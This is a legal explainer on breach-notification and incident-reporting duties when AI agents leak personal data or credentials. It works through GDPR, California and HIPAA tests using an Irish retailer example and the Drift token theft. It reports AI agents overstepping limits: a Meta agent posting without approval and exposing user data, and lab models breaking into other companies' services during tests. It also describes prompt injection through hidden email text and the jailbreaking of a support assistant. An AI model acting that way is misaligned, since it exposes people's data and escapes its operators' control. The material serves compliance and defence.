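# Breach notification and incident reporting when an AI agent leaks data

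## How AI agents leak data and which duties can follow

Breach notification is the legal duty to tell an authority, and often the people affected, that personal data have been lost or have reached someone who should not have them. Other laws require companies to report cyberattacks and serious outages, and some AI developers now have to report dangerous behaviour by their own systems. Much of this law is older than AI agents. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, when the obvious causes of a leak were careless employees and intruders. An AI agent can leak data without either, because it has access rights and chooses its own steps.

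An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, accounts and data. For example, a system that looks up a shop customer's order, checks the payment, issues the refund and writes to the customer is an agent, while a chatbot that explains the shop's refund policy may not be one. The operator is the organisation that runs an agent for its own purposes (the EU AI Act says "deployer"). The model provider, often a different company, develops the underlying model.

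The AI Act defines "AI system", but agentic AI has no settled legal meaning, as Navaie points out in *From Rights to Runtime*. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has suggested a loose definition. According to Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*, it covers systems that combine large language models with other tools and can probably plan, reason, take actions and learn. But breach law depends on what happened to the data and who was responsible for them, so an organisation gains little by arguing that its software was not an agent.

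### Why an agent can expose data

Personal data enter an agent when a user types them in or the agent reads them from an internal system. They leave through tool calls, which are requests to other programs to query a database, send an email or post a message. In the typical design that Navaie describes, a planner picks the steps, a model handles language and reasoning, a memory carries context forward, and a gateway checks each tool call before any data go out. If the gateway is missing or lax, a person who reviews only the agent's final answer may miss a leak that happened several steps earlier. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) similarly describes calls to internet services as in effect partial outputs, which can contain personal data even though the user never sees them.

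Most useful work requires a login, so an agent usually needs credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a system). The AEPD guidance separates user credentials, which open a particular person's mailbox or cloud files, from technical credentials, which open the organisation's accounts with outside services. Some agents need neither, because they view the screen and control the cursor and can therefore reach whatever the human user can.

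These access rights determine how much data an agent can leak. A single mistake can expose everyone in the customer table if the agent can export the whole table, but only one order if it can read just one at a time. The ICO's Tech Futures report on agentic AI lists connections to databases that an agent does not need, and the lack of any control over further sharing, among the signs of a poor implementation.

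An agent that uses one shared memory for several purposes can also leak data more slowly, by carrying it from one task into another. The AEPD guidance gives the example of a user's credentials, supplied for one purpose, becoming available when a different task calls for a login. An outsider can also ask an agent many harmless-looking questions and piece together confidential information from the replies. The agent log, which records the agent's instructions, tool calls, data access and outputs, also stores personal data, so the log that investigators need after a leak can itself leak.

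Testing helps less with agents than with ordinary software because small differences in a web page, a memory entry or the delay of a reply can lead an agent to take a different sequence of actions for the same request. Errors also build on one another. In an example from the same guidance, an agent sends a badly written database query, receives incomplete data and acts on them as if they were complete.

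It is unclear how often this leads to a leak. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* cites a survey by SailPoint, which sells identity-security software. In the survey, 39% of respondents said agents had accessed unauthorised systems, and 32% said agents had downloaded inappropriate data. These figures cannot be used as an incident rate because ITPro gives neither the sample nor the survey method.

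### Three situations

Who has which duties after a leak depends heavily on whose agent it was, whose data it exposed and whether an outsider was steering it. Meta provided a public example of each main combination in 2026.

In the simplest situation, an operator's own agent discloses the operator's own data. In March 2026 a software engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent then posted an answer there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, which drew on internal communications and an incident report. An employee followed the advice, which was partly wrong, and sensitive company and user data became accessible to engineers who were not authorised to see it.

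Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* both report that the exposure lasted almost two hours, while ITPro reports over two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale. All three accounts describe the data only in general terms, and none gives the number of people affected.

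Meta said that "no user data was mishandled", and The Decoder reports that the company had no evidence of anyone exploiting the access. A spokesperson also objected to blaming the agent. In a statement quoted by Landymore, the spokesperson said that the agent had only answered a question, that the post was labelled as coming from a bot, and that the engineer would have avoided the problem by making other checks. That is a fair account of the technical change, although the agent had still posted without permission. Who made the mistake matters more for Meta's engineering practice than for breach law, because unauthorised staff could reach user data either way. The incident is still an untypical agent leak, because a person had to trust the agent's advice and act on it, and the agent's own credentials played no reported part in the exposure.

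Notification gets harder when an operator's agent enters another organisation's systems, because the data holder (the organisation whose systems held the exposed data) is then separate from the operator. The data holder may have customers to notify even though it never ran an agent, and the operator may learn of the intrusion first. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" in testing by Irregular, an outside firm it had hired (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar disclosures in the preceding weeks. The OpenAI case involved a breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to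 admit…* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

An outsider can also turn an agent against its operator or the operator's customers. Schneier on Security's *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot* (2026) relays reports that attackers had persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to let them take over other people's accounts. A less visible method is prompt injection: instructions hidden in material an agent reads, which it then follows. The AEPD guidance describes an email with white text on a white background. A person sees nothing odd, but an agent that summarises the inbox reads the hidden text and may obey it, and nobody has to click on anything. (The guidance also uses the term for instructions that an attacker types to the agent directly.)

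As a minimum safeguard, the guidance recommends a "Rule of 2", which several authors have adapted from a 2021 rule for browser software. An agent may do at most two of three things: process material from uncontrolled sources, have access to sensitive information, and act automatically. A support agent that reads customers' messages, searches their records and sends replies without review does all three. However, the rule is designed to stop attackers, and it permits sensitive access and automatic action as long as the inputs are trustworthy. An agent with both can still put a customer file in the wrong place by mistake.

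The three situations can be hard to tell apart on the first day. A file in the wrong folder looks the same whether the agent misjudged who could read it or followed instructions hidden in a customer's email. Hidden instructions might also lead one company's agent to enter another company's systems, which would combine the second situation with the third.

### Who is responsible, and to whom

European data protection law places most duties on controllers and processors. *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, defines a controller as the body that decides, alone or with others, why and how personal data are processed, and a processor as a body that processes them on a controller's behalf. For example, a company that books business trips for its staff is the controller of their travel data, and an outside travel agency that makes the bookings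 on its instructions can be its processor.

An AI agent is neither a controller nor a processor. According to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, the Spanish position is that agents are a technical means of processing, not legal actors, so their autonomy does not change who is responsible. The ICO likewise holds organisations responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. The Dutch authority took the same position in a February 2026 warning.

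The AEPD guidance offers a practical way to apply this, which is to imagine that a person or an outside firm did what the agent did, work out the legal position, and only then consider what the technology changes. In its example, an agent finds a trip in an employee's calendar and books the transport and the hotel. The basic analysis is the same as for an office assistant or a hired travel agency with access to the same calendar. The method works well for deciding who is responsible for a disclosure. It helps less in finding out what happened, because an office assistant can explain afterwards why the file went where it did, while an agent's operator has to rely on what the log recorded.

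A personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to personal data being accidentally or unlawfully destroyed, lost or altered, or being disclosed or accessed without authorisation. The definition does not require an attacker or any human culprit. It also does not exempt disclosure within a single company, so an exposure like the one at Meta can qualify even if the data never leave the company. Separate tests determine whether an organisation must report a given breach.

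Four kinds of duty can follow from a leak:

- Data protection law requires notice of certain personal data breaches to a regulator, to the people concerned, or to both.
- Cybersecurity law requires organisations in covered sectors to report significant incidents in their networks and systems, whether or not personal data leaked.
- AI-incident rules require a report to an authority because an AI system misbehaved or caused harm, again whether or not personal data leaked, and they fall mainly on the companies that develop AI.
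- Insurance policies and commercial contracts add private duties to tell an insurer, a customer or a business partner, and a late notice can put the insurance cover at risk.

A single leak can trigger several of these duties at once. The recipients and deadlines differ, and reporting to one recipient usually does not satisfy the duty to report to another.

### An example: the Irish retailer

Suppose a retailer in Ireland runs an AI agent for customer support. The agent posts an export from the customer database in a support ticket that an outside contractor's staff can read. The export contains the names, email addresses and order histories of 2,400 customers in the EU and 600 residents of California. It also contains a database credential that still works.

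This is the first situation, at least on the facts known at the start, because the retailer's own agent has disclosed the retailer's own data. The retailer is operator, data holder and controller at once. If a support employee had pasted the same file into the same ticket, the retailer would clearly be responsible for dealing with the disclosure. Under the Spanish method, the agent's involvement does not change that.

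Article 3 of the GDPR covers processing in the context of the activities of a controller's establishment in the Union. The retailer's establishment is in Ireland, so the GDPR protects all 3,000 people in the file, including the 600 Californians. California's own breach law may also apply to those 600.

The customer list exposes a fixed set of people and facts that the retailer can count. But the key may open the database behind the list, so the possible exposure depends on what access the key gives and whether anyone used it before the retailer disabled it.

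An automated alert about the export fires on Friday at 18:05, but no one sees it until an engineer reads it on Monday at 09:00, 62 hours and 55 minutes later. The engineer does not know whether any of the contractor's staff opened the file, whether anyone tried the key, or why the agent chose that ticket. It is also unclear when the retailer's time to report began, because many notification deadlines run from awareness (US laws usually use the term "discovery").

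## Deciding whether the leak is a reportable breach of personal data

On Monday morning, the Irish retailer knows little more than that its agent posted a customer list where a contractor's staff could read it. It has to decide whether this is a personal data breach and, if so, whether it is serious enough to report. The answers can differ under European and American law, even for the same file. Exposed credentials raise separate problems, so this analysis covers only the customer list.

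### A breach without a human culprit

Under Article 4(12) of the GDPR, an incident is a personal data breach only if a breach of security leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The UK GDPR uses the same definition. Data are personal if they relate to an identified or identifiable person.

A human perpetrator "has never been an element" of a personal data breach, the law firm HSF Kramer wrote in July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Accidents also count, so the retailer can conclude that a breach has occurred before it knows whether its agent misjudged who could read the ticket or followed someone's hidden instructions.

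The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains the definition in *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). It distinguishes breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and one incident can be all three at once. An agent breaches confidentiality if it posts a customer list in the wrong place, integrity if it overwrites customers' addresses with wrong ones, and availability if it deletes the customer table. The EDPB counts even a temporary loss of availability as a breach, unless it results from planned maintenance.

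The words "leading to" exclude security weaknesses that have not affected any personal data. If an agent could export the whole customer table but has only ever opened the single orders it needed, the operator has a weakness to fix but no personal data breach. The GDPR's definition of processing describes disclosure as including "otherwise making available", so the retailer's list was probably disclosed as soon as it became readable in the ticket, even if nobody opened it, though whether anyone read it affects the risk.

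On 14 September 2026 Francisco Pérez Bes, deputy director of Spain's AEPD, announced the first notification the agency had received of a breach carried out with an AI agent. According to the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, the agent searched generic files for vulnerabilities and logged in. It then searched on its own for flaws in the application and found one that let it change personal data and open invoices. Under the EDPB's classification, this would be a breach of both integrity and confidentiality.

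The evidence is thin. Pérez Bes wrote that all the information came from the affected organisation's own notification and "will require further analysis" (translated in Markovic, 2026, *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*). The agency named neither the organisation nor the model (Constantin, 2026, *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent*). Pérez Bes also wrote that a single notification does not establish a statistical trend, and that the attacker's use of a particular model does not mean anyone had compromised the model or its provider.

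The Spanish case also provides little evidence about operators whose own agents leak data. The AEPD post describes the agent as a tool used by a third party. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*, infers from this that an attacker was using the agent and that it was not acting on its own, which seems right. An operator whose agent had sent a file to the wrong person might have reported a misdirected file without mentioning the agent. The AEPD (2026) received 204 notifications through its online form in January 2026, and 140 of them gave an external origin. Internal mistakes presumably account for many of the other 64, but the totals do not show whether any involved an agent.

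### When an agent's mistake is a breach of security

The hardest element to assess is "breach of security", because an agent can cause harm while doing only what its permissions allow. The GDPR does not define the phrase, but its security principle in Article 5 requires protection against unauthorised or unlawful processing and against accidental loss, destruction or damage. The EDPB adds that a security incident can arise from internal processing that breaches security principles, as well as from an outside attack.

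Suppose a company lets its personnel agent read sickness records and post in any of its chat channels. A manager asks for a staffing update, and the agent posts the names and diagnoses of absent employees in a channel that the whole sales team can read. Although the access controls worked as configured, the sales team had no authority to see the diagnoses, and the EDPB treats data accidentally sent to the wrong department as a breach of confidentiality. The agent's technical permissions don't establish who was entitled to receive the data. If anything, a setting that lets an agent post sickness records in any channel is evidence of weak security. There would be no unauthorised disclosure if the only reader were a personnel officer who could already see those records.

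It is harder to decide whether unlawfully combining records is a personal data breach. Suppose a shop's marketing agent merges order histories with support chats, guesses which customers are pregnant and picks their special offers accordingly. The agent is allowed to read both sources, and nobody outside the marketing team sees the result. This could easily violate the GDPR even if it is not a personal data breach, because the shop needs a lawful basis for such profiling and customers did not write to support for that purpose.

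The EDPB guidelines give some support to a broad reading, because they say that unauthorised or unlawful processing may include "any other form of processing which violates the GDPR". On that view, the marketing agent has breached security, because the security principle covers unlawful processing. But the phrase "unauthorised or unlawful processing" comes from Article 5 and is not in the definition of a breach. The broad reading would also make the words "breach of security" almost redundant, since a company would have to consider a breach notification whenever it kept data too long or wrote a poor privacy notice.

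On the narrower and better reading, unlawful processing is a personal data breach only if a failure of security leads to one of the listed results. The marketing agent could still cause such a breach. If it wrote its guesses over accurate customer records, it would have altered data. If it reached the support chats with a login it was never supposed to use, that would be unauthorised access, and the GDPR's definition does not require the access to be by a person.

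An organisation can also suffer a breach without having broken the security rules. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, that unauthorised disclosure by outsiders does not by itself prove that the agency's security was inadequate. A notification is therefore not an admission of illegality, although it invites scrutiny. HSF Kramer notes that an organisation that suffers an attack will face the usual questions about its own security, whatever the attacker was.

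Sending data to a model provider is the most common of these situations, since an agent that runs on an outside company's model sends that company data every time it works. The disclosure is authorised if the operator has chosen the provider, has a proper processor contract with it and allows this kind of data to go there. If the agent instead uploads a customer file to a transcription website it found by itself, the website is an unauthorised recipient and the upload is probably a breach.

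An operator that deliberately uses a provider without the contract or transfer safeguards the GDPR requires falls between these cases. The Dutch data protection authority made a useful distinction in August 2024, after several notifications about employees who had typed personal data into chatbots. It said this was a data breach if the employee had broken the employer's rules. If the employer's policy allowed it, the authority said there was no data breach, although the practice was often unlawful.

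That line fits agents reasonably well, but applying it depends on what the operator approved. An operator that lets its agent use any tool in an online catalogue has approved tool use in general. It is hard to argue that it has also decided to give its customers' data to every company in the catalogue, so a cautious operator would assess an unexpected upload as a breach.

HSF Kramer warns that investigators who use an externally hosted model for forensic analysis may disclose compromised personal data to yet another provider, possibly in another country. The retailer's engineer should therefore not paste the customer list into an outside chatbot to find out what it contains.

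### Risk and high risk

The controller must notify the data protection authority of a breach unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms. It must also tell the people affected if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. When facts are missing, the first test favours notifying the authority, because the controller needs grounds for thinking that a risk is unlikely. The controller does not have to tell individuals until a high risk appears likely, and the EDPB says this higher threshold is meant to protect them from notification fatigue.

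Risk here means both how likely harm is and how bad it would be. The harm can be financial or physical, or it can be discrimination, humiliation or damage to someone's reputation. The EDPB says controllers should consider damage likely when the data reveal such things as a person's health, religion, political opinions or sex life. Context can also make ordinary data dangerous. Disclosing a name and address usually does little harm, but the consequences could be very severe if a birth parent received an adoptive parent's name and address.

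The EDPB recommends seven factors, which work out as follows for the retailer's list:

| Factor | How it affects risk | The retailer's customer list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of breach | Disclosure and loss of the same record can harm people differently | Disclosure; the retailer still has its data |
| Nature, sensitivity and volume of data | Combinations are usually more sensitive than single items | Names, email addresses and order histories; worse if the orders reveal illness or pregnancy |
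| Ease of identification | Some data identify people directly, others only after matching | Immediate, because the names are in the file |
| Severity of consequences | Depends partly on who has the data and how long the effects last | Convincing scam emails about real orders, if the list spreads beyond the contractor |
| Special characteristics of individuals | Children and other vulnerable people may face greater danger | Unknown until the retailer checks who its customers are |
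| Special characteristics of the controller | A breach at a medical organisation is a greater threat than one involving a newspaper's mailing list | An ordinary shop, unless it sells something sensitive |
| Number of people | More people usually means more impact, but one person can suffer severely | 3,000 |

The retailer's best argument against notifying is that it knows the contractor. The EDPB accepts that a regular supplier may be a "trusted" recipient if the controller can reasonably expect it not to read the data, or at least to return them and do nothing further with them. A breach has still happened, but because the recipient is trusted, it may be unlikely to put anyone at risk, in which case the retailer doesn't have to notify anyone. To rely on this, the retailer would want the contractor's written confirmation that its staff have deleted any copies, and access records for the ticket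 that are consistent with what the contractor says.

Such a promise may be less reliable if the recipient also uses agents. The contractor's staff could truthfully say they never opened the file even though a ticket-sorting agent had already read it and stored a summary in its memory. The retailer should ask whether any person or automated system has read the file.

On Monday morning the retailer has none of this information. It cannot yet say that a risk is unlikely, so it should notify Ireland's Data Protection Commission unless reassuring answers arrive in time. The EDPB also advises notifying in doubtful cases. It is less clear that the retailer must write to the customers. A high risk seems unlikely for names, email addresses and ordinary purchases in a known contractor's ticket system, but the order histories could change that if the shop sells pregnancy tests or HIV self-tests.

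Under the GDPR, the controller also does not have to tell individuals about a high-risk breach if the data were unintelligible to the recipient, for instance because of strong encryption, or if the controller has since acted to make the high risk unlikely to materialise. If contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort, the controller must use a public announcement or something equally effective. The authority can overrule a controller's decision not to tell people.

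Even if the controller decides not to notify, it must document the breach, including its effects and the remedial action. The EDPB also recommends recording why a risk seemed unlikely. The controller must reassess its decision if the facts change. For example, if the retailer decides on Wednesday that the contractor is trustworthy, and on Friday a customer forwards a scam email that quotes a real order number, the retailer would have to reopen its decision. A controller that fails to notify when the law requires it can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover.

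The EU may soon raise the threshold for notifying the authority. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring notification only where a breach is "likely to result in a high risk" (LexBlog, 2025). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* says the aim is to focus on higher-risk incidents. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the higher threshold in February 2026, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

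None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 and notes that any part of the text can still change.

The proposed wording would particularly affect agent leaks, because their operators often lack facts at the start. Under the present rule, not knowing whether anyone opened the list is a reason to notify the authority. The proposed rule would make that uncertainty closer to a reason not to notify, and the retailer could probably just record this incident internally. Authorities would have fewer trivial notifications to read, but they would also see fewer of the small agent errors that might reveal a common fault. UK law would not change.

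### American tests: listed data and presumed breaches

The United States has no general federal breach rule like the GDPR's. Every state has its own breach statute, and federal rules cover particular sectors such as health care. State statutes typically cover only the kinds of data they list, so they are much narrower than the GDPR.

California's statute for businesses, section 1798.82 of the Civil Code, covers a person's name only in combination with another item it lists, such as a social security number, a passport number, medical information, genetic data, or a payment card number together with the code that gives access to the account. It covers an email address only together with a password or security answer that would open an online account.

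The retailer's list contains names, email addresses and order histories. Even if the retailer does business in California, it probably owes the 600 Californians no notice under this statute, although the GDPR protects them. The main doubt is again about what they bought, because the statute's definition of medical information includes information about a person's physical condition, and a record of who buys glucose test strips might qualify.

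California also requires "unauthorized acquisition" of the data. A business must notify if an unauthorised person has acquired the listed data, or if it reasonably believes that one has. Had the list contained passport numbers, reliable records showing that nobody had opened or copied the file could have established that California did not require notification. In Ireland the same records would help in assessing the risk, but the disclosure would still be a breach. In 2019 New York expanded its definition of a breach to cover unauthorised access as well as acquisition.

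Once an unauthorized person has acquired listed data, however, California's law is stricter than the GDPR. It has no exemption for breaches that are unlikely to cause harm, so the business must notify even if the recipient seems trustworthy, unless the good-faith exception applies. Many other states excuse notice when an investigation finds that harm is unlikely.

Health data fall under a different kind of test. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, applies to health insurers, most health-care providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. Under its breach rule, 45 CFR 164.402, any acquisition, access, use or disclosure of patient information that the privacy rules do not permit is presumed to be a breach. The organisation can rebut the presumption by demonstrating a "low probability" of compromise. Its risk assessment must consider at least four factors:

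- the nature and extent of the information, including how easily someone could identify the patients
- who used or received it without authority
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk

If a hospital's agent sends a discharge summary to the wrong clinic, the full name and diagnosis weigh in favour of notification, while the clinic's own confidentiality duties weigh against it. Access records may show whether anyone there opened the summary, and a credible confirmation of deletion would further weaken the case for notification. The hospital is assessing whether the information was compromised. An earlier version of the rule was based on significant harm to the patient, but the US health department dropped that standard in 2013.

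HIPAA's definition of a breach includes impermissible "use", so a hospital agent that merges patient files for a forbidden purpose can trigger the presumption of a breach even if no data leave the hospital. On the narrower reading of the GDPR, the same merger would be unlawful processing but not a personal data breach.

### Good-faith exceptions and the word "agent"

Both American laws excuse some innocent mistakes. In California, it is not a breach when an "employee or agent" of a business acquires personal information in good faith for the purposes of the business, as long as nobody uses the information or discloses it further without authority. The statute dates from 2002 and does not define "agent", so an operator might argue that the term covers its AI agent.

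The argument has some force. The exception spares people pointless letters when data have stayed inside a business and nobody has misused them. If a clerk looking for an invoice opens a folder of social security numbers by mistake and closes it without using them, the business need not notify anyone. It would be odd if the same slip by software required thousands of letters. California law also accepts that programs can act for people in some settings. Its statute on electronic transactions, part of the same Civil Code, gives legal effect to contracts formed by an "electronic agent".

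But that statute dates from 1999, so the legislature already had a term for software that acts by itself when it wrote "employee or agent" three years later, and it did not use that term. In ordinary agency law, an agent is a person or an organisation. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". HSF Kramer similarly says that civil liability has to rest with the people or organisations around an AI agent, because the agent is not a legal person. Good faith is also awkward to apply to software. A court could look at the operator's good faith instead, but it would then be treating the program as the operator's tool.

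The narrow reading therefore looks stronger, though the question seems to be untested and may matter less than it appears to. If an AI agent is a tool, then the business that runs it is the one retrieving the data. California's duty to notify requires acquisition by an unauthorised person, and a business that pulls its own records into its own software has not obviously given them to such a person. The operator may therefore have no duty to notify even without the exception. If the agent then posts the records where outsiders can get them, the exception would not help anyway, because it no longer applies once there is further unauthorised disclosure.

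The good-faith exception is more promising for disclosures to outside model providers. A provider is a company, so it can be an agent in the ordinary legal sense, at least if its relationship with the operator amounts to agency. If the operator's software sent social security numbers to the provider by mistake, the operator could argue that the provider acquired them in good faith for the operator's purposes. That argument would be much weaker if the provider had used the numbers to train a model, since the exception requires that the information not be used.

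HIPAA's wording is less open to argument. Its first exception covers unintentional acquisition, access or use by a workforce member or a person acting under the organisation's authority, if it was in good faith, was within the scope of that authority, and led to no further impermissible use or disclosure. The rules define the workforce as employees, volunteers, trainees and "other persons" under the organisation's direct control, and a person as a human being or a legal entity, so software is neither a workforce member nor a person. The best counterargument is again that the agent was only the tool of an employee acting in good faith.

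A hospital will often not need that argument, because the exception can apply to the recipient. The US health department gives the example of a nurse who emails patient information to a billing employee by mistake. The billing employee opens the email, notices the error, alerts the nurse and deletes it. If an AI agent had sent the email, the billing employee would still be a workforce member who had opened it unintentionally and in good faith. A separate exception, for inadvertent disclosure between colleagues, is harder to use because it requires the sender to be "a person who is authorized to access" patient information.

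The same approach would apply to the retailer if its list had included passport numbers. The contractor's human staff are the ones who may have acquired the data, so how the term "agent" applies to software would not matter. The retailer would have to show that those staff were its agents in the ordinary sense, which outside contractors often are not, and that they had opened the file to do the retailer's work.

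## When the agent exposes passwords, keys or access tokens

The file that the Irish retailer's agent posted contains a key to the customer database as well as the customer list. The key still works on Monday morning, and the retailer cannot yet tell how much data the key has exposed.

A machine key is often not personal data, because it is a random string that identifies a program. If it opens only a folder of product photographs, a company that loses it has no reason to notify anyone under data protection law. If it opens a table of patients, whoever holds it may be able to read every record, so the legal analysis has to start from the data behind the key. A customer's password is different because it relates to a person, and some laws cover it directly.

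### From revocation to a decision on notice

The retailer should revoke the key before addressing any legal question. Deleting the ticket is not enough, since someone may already have copied the key. The engineer has to make the database reject the key and close any sessions opened with it, because a session can stay open after the key is revoked. Disabling the database account is safer than deleting it, because deletion might also remove its access records. The support agent will stop working until it gets a new key, but that is a smaller problem than leaving the customer database exposed.

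The retailer then has to establish what the key gave access to, based on all the permissions it had while it was exposed, including those the agent never used. The retailer should also check for other credentials that someone could have found using the key. For example, if a customer once pasted a password into a support message, the leaked key may have given access to a second system, and the retailer has to go through the same steps there.

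The retailer then needs to check the database's access records to find out whether anyone else used the key. The agent log is not enough, because it does not record outsiders who connect directly to the database. Many of the database entries will be legitimate, since the agent was using the same key all weekend, but the network address of each connection usually distinguishes the agent from an outsider. The address would not reveal someone who was steering the agent by prompt injection, so the retailer needs the agent log as well.

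Only after these steps can the retailer make a well-founded decision about notice, although a legal deadline may force it to decide earlier.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers used the access tokens of Drift, an AI chat product owned by the sales software company Salesloft, to get into the systems of companies that had installed it. Businesses put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors, and many had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept customer records. The connection used OAuth tokens, which let one application into another without a password.

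According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on the code platform GitHub between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. The chat agent did not leak them itself, but the consequences would have been much the same if it had, because the tokens worked for anyone who had them.

The attackers exported data from Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August and searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Google's investigators conclude in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) that the main aim was to harvest more credentials.

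Google's threat intelligence team told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, though this is not a count of confirmed thefts. Okta, which sells login software, also used Drift. Its logs showed attempts to use a stolen token on its Salesforce account, but they failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses (Okta's *The Salesloft incident*).

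Revoking the tokens took several rounds. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active access tokens, along with the refresh tokens that a program uses to obtain new ones. Customers' administrators then had to log in again to restore the connection. Salesloft believed then that the theft had affected only customers who had linked Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Google's investigators reported that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and they advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

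Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys they managed themselves. Those customers had to revoke each key inside the other service. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

The news also travelled in stages. Google, Salesforce and Salesloft notified affected organisations, some of which then had customers of their own to tell. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published an unusually detailed account of its part:

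| Date (2025) | What happened at Cloudflare |
| --- | --- |
| 12 August | The attacker logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen credential |
| 17 August | The attacker copies the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, then deletes the export job |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes the Drift connections; Cloudflare does not yet know that this concerns it |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
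| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers by email and on their dashboards |

Revocation therefore came three days after the theft of Cloudflare's support cases, and Cloudflare's customers heard of the theft 16 days after it happened. In the meantime, Cloudflare disabled the Drift account, disconnected every outside service from Salesforce and issued new secrets. It also scanned the stolen text for strings that looked like its own keys and found 104 of its API tokens, even though it does not ask customers to put credentials in support cases. It had found no suspicious activity with any of the tokens but replaced them all. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, also searched its support cases for credentials and promised to contact customers if it found sensitive information in theirs.

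After Drift, attackers used the same method on Gainsight, another application that connects to Salesforce. They began stealing and reusing its tokens in late October 2025, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*.

### When nobody recorded access

Cloudflare could reconstruct the deleted export job from other logs. Many organisations won't be able to do the same, particularly if their agent uses a database that records errors but not successful queries. They can revoke the key and say what it gave access to, but they cannot show that nobody used it.

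The EDPB's breach examples deal with a similar problem in ransomware attacks. In one, a manufacturer used logs of all the data leaving its systems to establish that the attacker had copied nothing. The manufacturer had also encrypted the data and restored them within hours, so it did not have to notify the authority. The EDPB warns that sophisticated malware can edit logs, so a missing entry proves little unless the company keeps copies of the logs on a separate server. If details of the intrusion remain uncertain, the controller should assess the risk based on the worse scenario.

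For an exposed key, the worse scenario is that someone used it to copy whatever data it gave access to. This possibility does not always require notification, because other evidence may show that misuse was unlikely. A key that two colleagues could see for ten minutes is less dangerous than one on a public code site, where automated scanners look for keys. If the database accepted connections only from inside the company's network, as in Okta's defence, outsiders probably could not have used the key, even if nobody recorded their attempts. Without such evidence, a European controller will struggle to argue that a risk is unlikely.

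California law is less clear on missing records. Notice requires at least a reasonable belief that an unauthorised person acquired the data, and a mere possibility may not meet that test. A business could argue that a lack of logs is not evidence of theft. That is a fair reading of the statute, but it rewards companies for not checking who accessed their data, and a court might not be sympathetic if strangers had held the key for days. A sudden surge in logins to customer accounts would make the argument hard to defend.

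### Laws that cover credentials directly

California's breach statute has covered online login details for more than a decade. The California Board of Psychology (2013) described the bill that added them. The current text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025), applies when a username or email address leaks together with the password or security answer. Florida, Illinois and New York have similar provisions, and none of the four states requires a name or social security number to have leaked as well.

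California's duty to notify is owed to residents whose information someone has acquired. An agent's own database login may consist of a username and a password, but it belongs to a program and is not any resident's information. If the agent had instead posted a Californian employee's email address and password for an online account, the statute could require notice to that employee.

The statute also covers keys to encrypted data. Suppose a thief copies a company's encrypted customer records in May, and in September the company's agent posts the decryption key on a public forum. The theft alone may not have required notice, because nobody could read the records. But if the company reasonably believes that the thief now has the key and could use it to read them, it must notify the affected Californians.

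The GDPR has no separate category for credentials, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission has applied the law's breach rules strictly to passwords. Its *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* concerned Facebook passwords that Meta had accidentally stored in readable form on internal systems. In September 2024 the regulator decided that this was a personal data breach and fined Meta €91 million. Of that, €8 million was for failing to notify the breach in time, €8 million was for failing to document it, and the rest was for inadequate security.

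Meta had found no evidence that any employee had looked at the passwords, and the employees who could have done so were bound by confidentiality agreements. *DPC Adopts Broad Interpretation of Definition of “Personal Data Breach”*, by the law firm Matheson, explains that the regulator still found a breach because the passwords were available to unauthorised staff. As of early 2025, Meta was appealing, partly over this reading of the definition.

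A leaked key may not make the data behind it available in the same sense as Meta's passwords, which staff could read in logs. Someone with a database key still has to connect and run a query. But if the recipients can use the key from where they are, that step may take seconds, and a controller in Ireland would be unwise to rely on the difference.

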